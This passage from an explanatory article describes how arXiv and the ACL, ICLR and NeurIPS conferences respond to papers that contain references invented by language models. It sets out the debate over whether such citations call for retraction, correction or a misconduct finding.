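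That worry is reasonable given the number of papers. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, twice as many as two years earlier. If 3.6% of them contained false references, in line with the rise that Zhao and colleagues found in arXiv papers with a few unmatched references, arXiv would have had about 1,450 papers to investigate that month.

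### arXiv's submission limit

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each author to two new submissions a month and three under consideration at once. These limits apply to all authors, whether or not they have used a language model, and are not a penalty for fabricated references.

Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and decides how many papers an author can reasonably submit with the help of AI. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. The limit may give moderators more time for each paper, but it won't stop someone from posting one careless paper a month.

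### Conference rules

In 2026, the language-processing conference ACL rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted, because they contained nonexistent references. Reviewers had spotted such references in other papers during normal review, and the organizers had rejected those submissions. The organizers then ran an automated check on the final versions of the accepted papers, and human experts confirmed every reference it flagged. ACL says it could use the automated system at this stage because the papers no longer had to be anonymous.

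The organizers knew that some authors might already have made travel plans. They announced the rejections and later added that the papers would have to go through the normal resubmission process. In their statement, they set no minimum number of false references, and they treat a nonexistent reference as a violation whether a person or a language model wrote it.

ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, also sets no minimum number of hallucinated references for rejecting a paper at its 2026 meeting. It treats them as a breach of its code of ethics and rejects papers that contain them. ICLR uses software that looks for AI-written text to narrow down which papers to check, but the software makes mistakes, so ICLR acts only when a senior organizer finds concrete evidence. Reviewers who post very poor reviews containing hallucinated references or false claims can also have their own papers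 rejected.

NeurIPS, where GPTZero found the 100 false references, says in its reviewing guidelines that authors in 2026 must verify their references and are fully responsible for them. For breaches of its code of ethics in general, NeurIPS can withdraw a paper's publication status, share the authors' names with related conferences, inform their institutions and restrict future submissions. It can investigate even after the conference is over.

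### Misconduct, negligence or honest mistake?

Researchers disagree about how seriously to treat a false reference. In a commentary published with the *Lancet* audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading medical journals, argue that any paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted. They write that authors take responsibility for the entire paper and that retractions might make others check more carefully.

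Resnik and Hosseini distinguish references that a paper's conclusions depend on from trivial ones, and Resnik told Retraction Watch that the decision to retract should depend on the citation's role. A correction isn't enough when a conclusion's only support is a nonexistent paper. Topaz agrees, and considers a correction more proportionate than a retraction when one or two false references are incidental to the findings. This seems right if the purpose of a retraction is to warn readers that they can't rely on a paper's conclusions.

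But a trivial reference can still be evidence of how the authors worked. Nobody can have read a nonexistent paper, and authors who didn't check their references may not have checked their data or methods either. Dietterich gives a similar reason for arXiv's ban, that "we can't trust anything in the paper". Jessica (2026), in *machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, asks what one hallucinated reference tells us about the rest of a paper. Zhao and colleagues found a much higher rate of false references in manuscripts that arXiv rejected, which suggests some connection, but they don't show how often a paper with one false reference has other serious faults.

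A Retraction Watch reader raised another objection: authors also misuse real papers they haven't read properly, and journals don't automatically retract their work. Another reader replied that journals should. Baethge and Jergas estimate that 8.0% of uses of a source in medical papers are seriously wrong. If these errors were scattered at random, about 92% of papers that used 30 sources would contain at least one, so under such a strict rule journals would have to retract most of the medical literature.

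Whether a false reference counts as misconduct depends on what the authors knew and intended. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at PLOS, told Retraction Watch that the definition of research misconduct includes intent, and that institutions rather than journals decide whether a case meets it. Topaz considers many of the cases honest mistakes. ACL is stricter, calling a fabricated citation a serious breach of ethics and the use of an automated system to generate one "equally unacceptable".

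Submitting a model's reference list unchecked, when the author knows that models invent references, seems closer to negligence than to an honest mistake, unless there is evidence that the author knew a reference was false. A journal can act on the paper without settling which it was. Retraction was a reasonable response to the *PNAS* commentary because so few of its sources were real, even if its authors never meant to deceive anyone.

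### Procedures

Reference screening doesn't test experimental procedures, so a manuscript could pass with a heating step that nobody carried out. arXiv's ban covers invented results only when there is clear proof, such as a leftover note from the model, which an author can delete. Computer science conferences can also ask for code and data. NeurIPS encourages authors to submit both, and expects an explanation if the code can't run on its own. Reviewers can then compare the described method with the code, as auditors have done with papers by AI agents. For a laboratory experiment, the closest equivalent would be checking the notebooks and raw instrument output.
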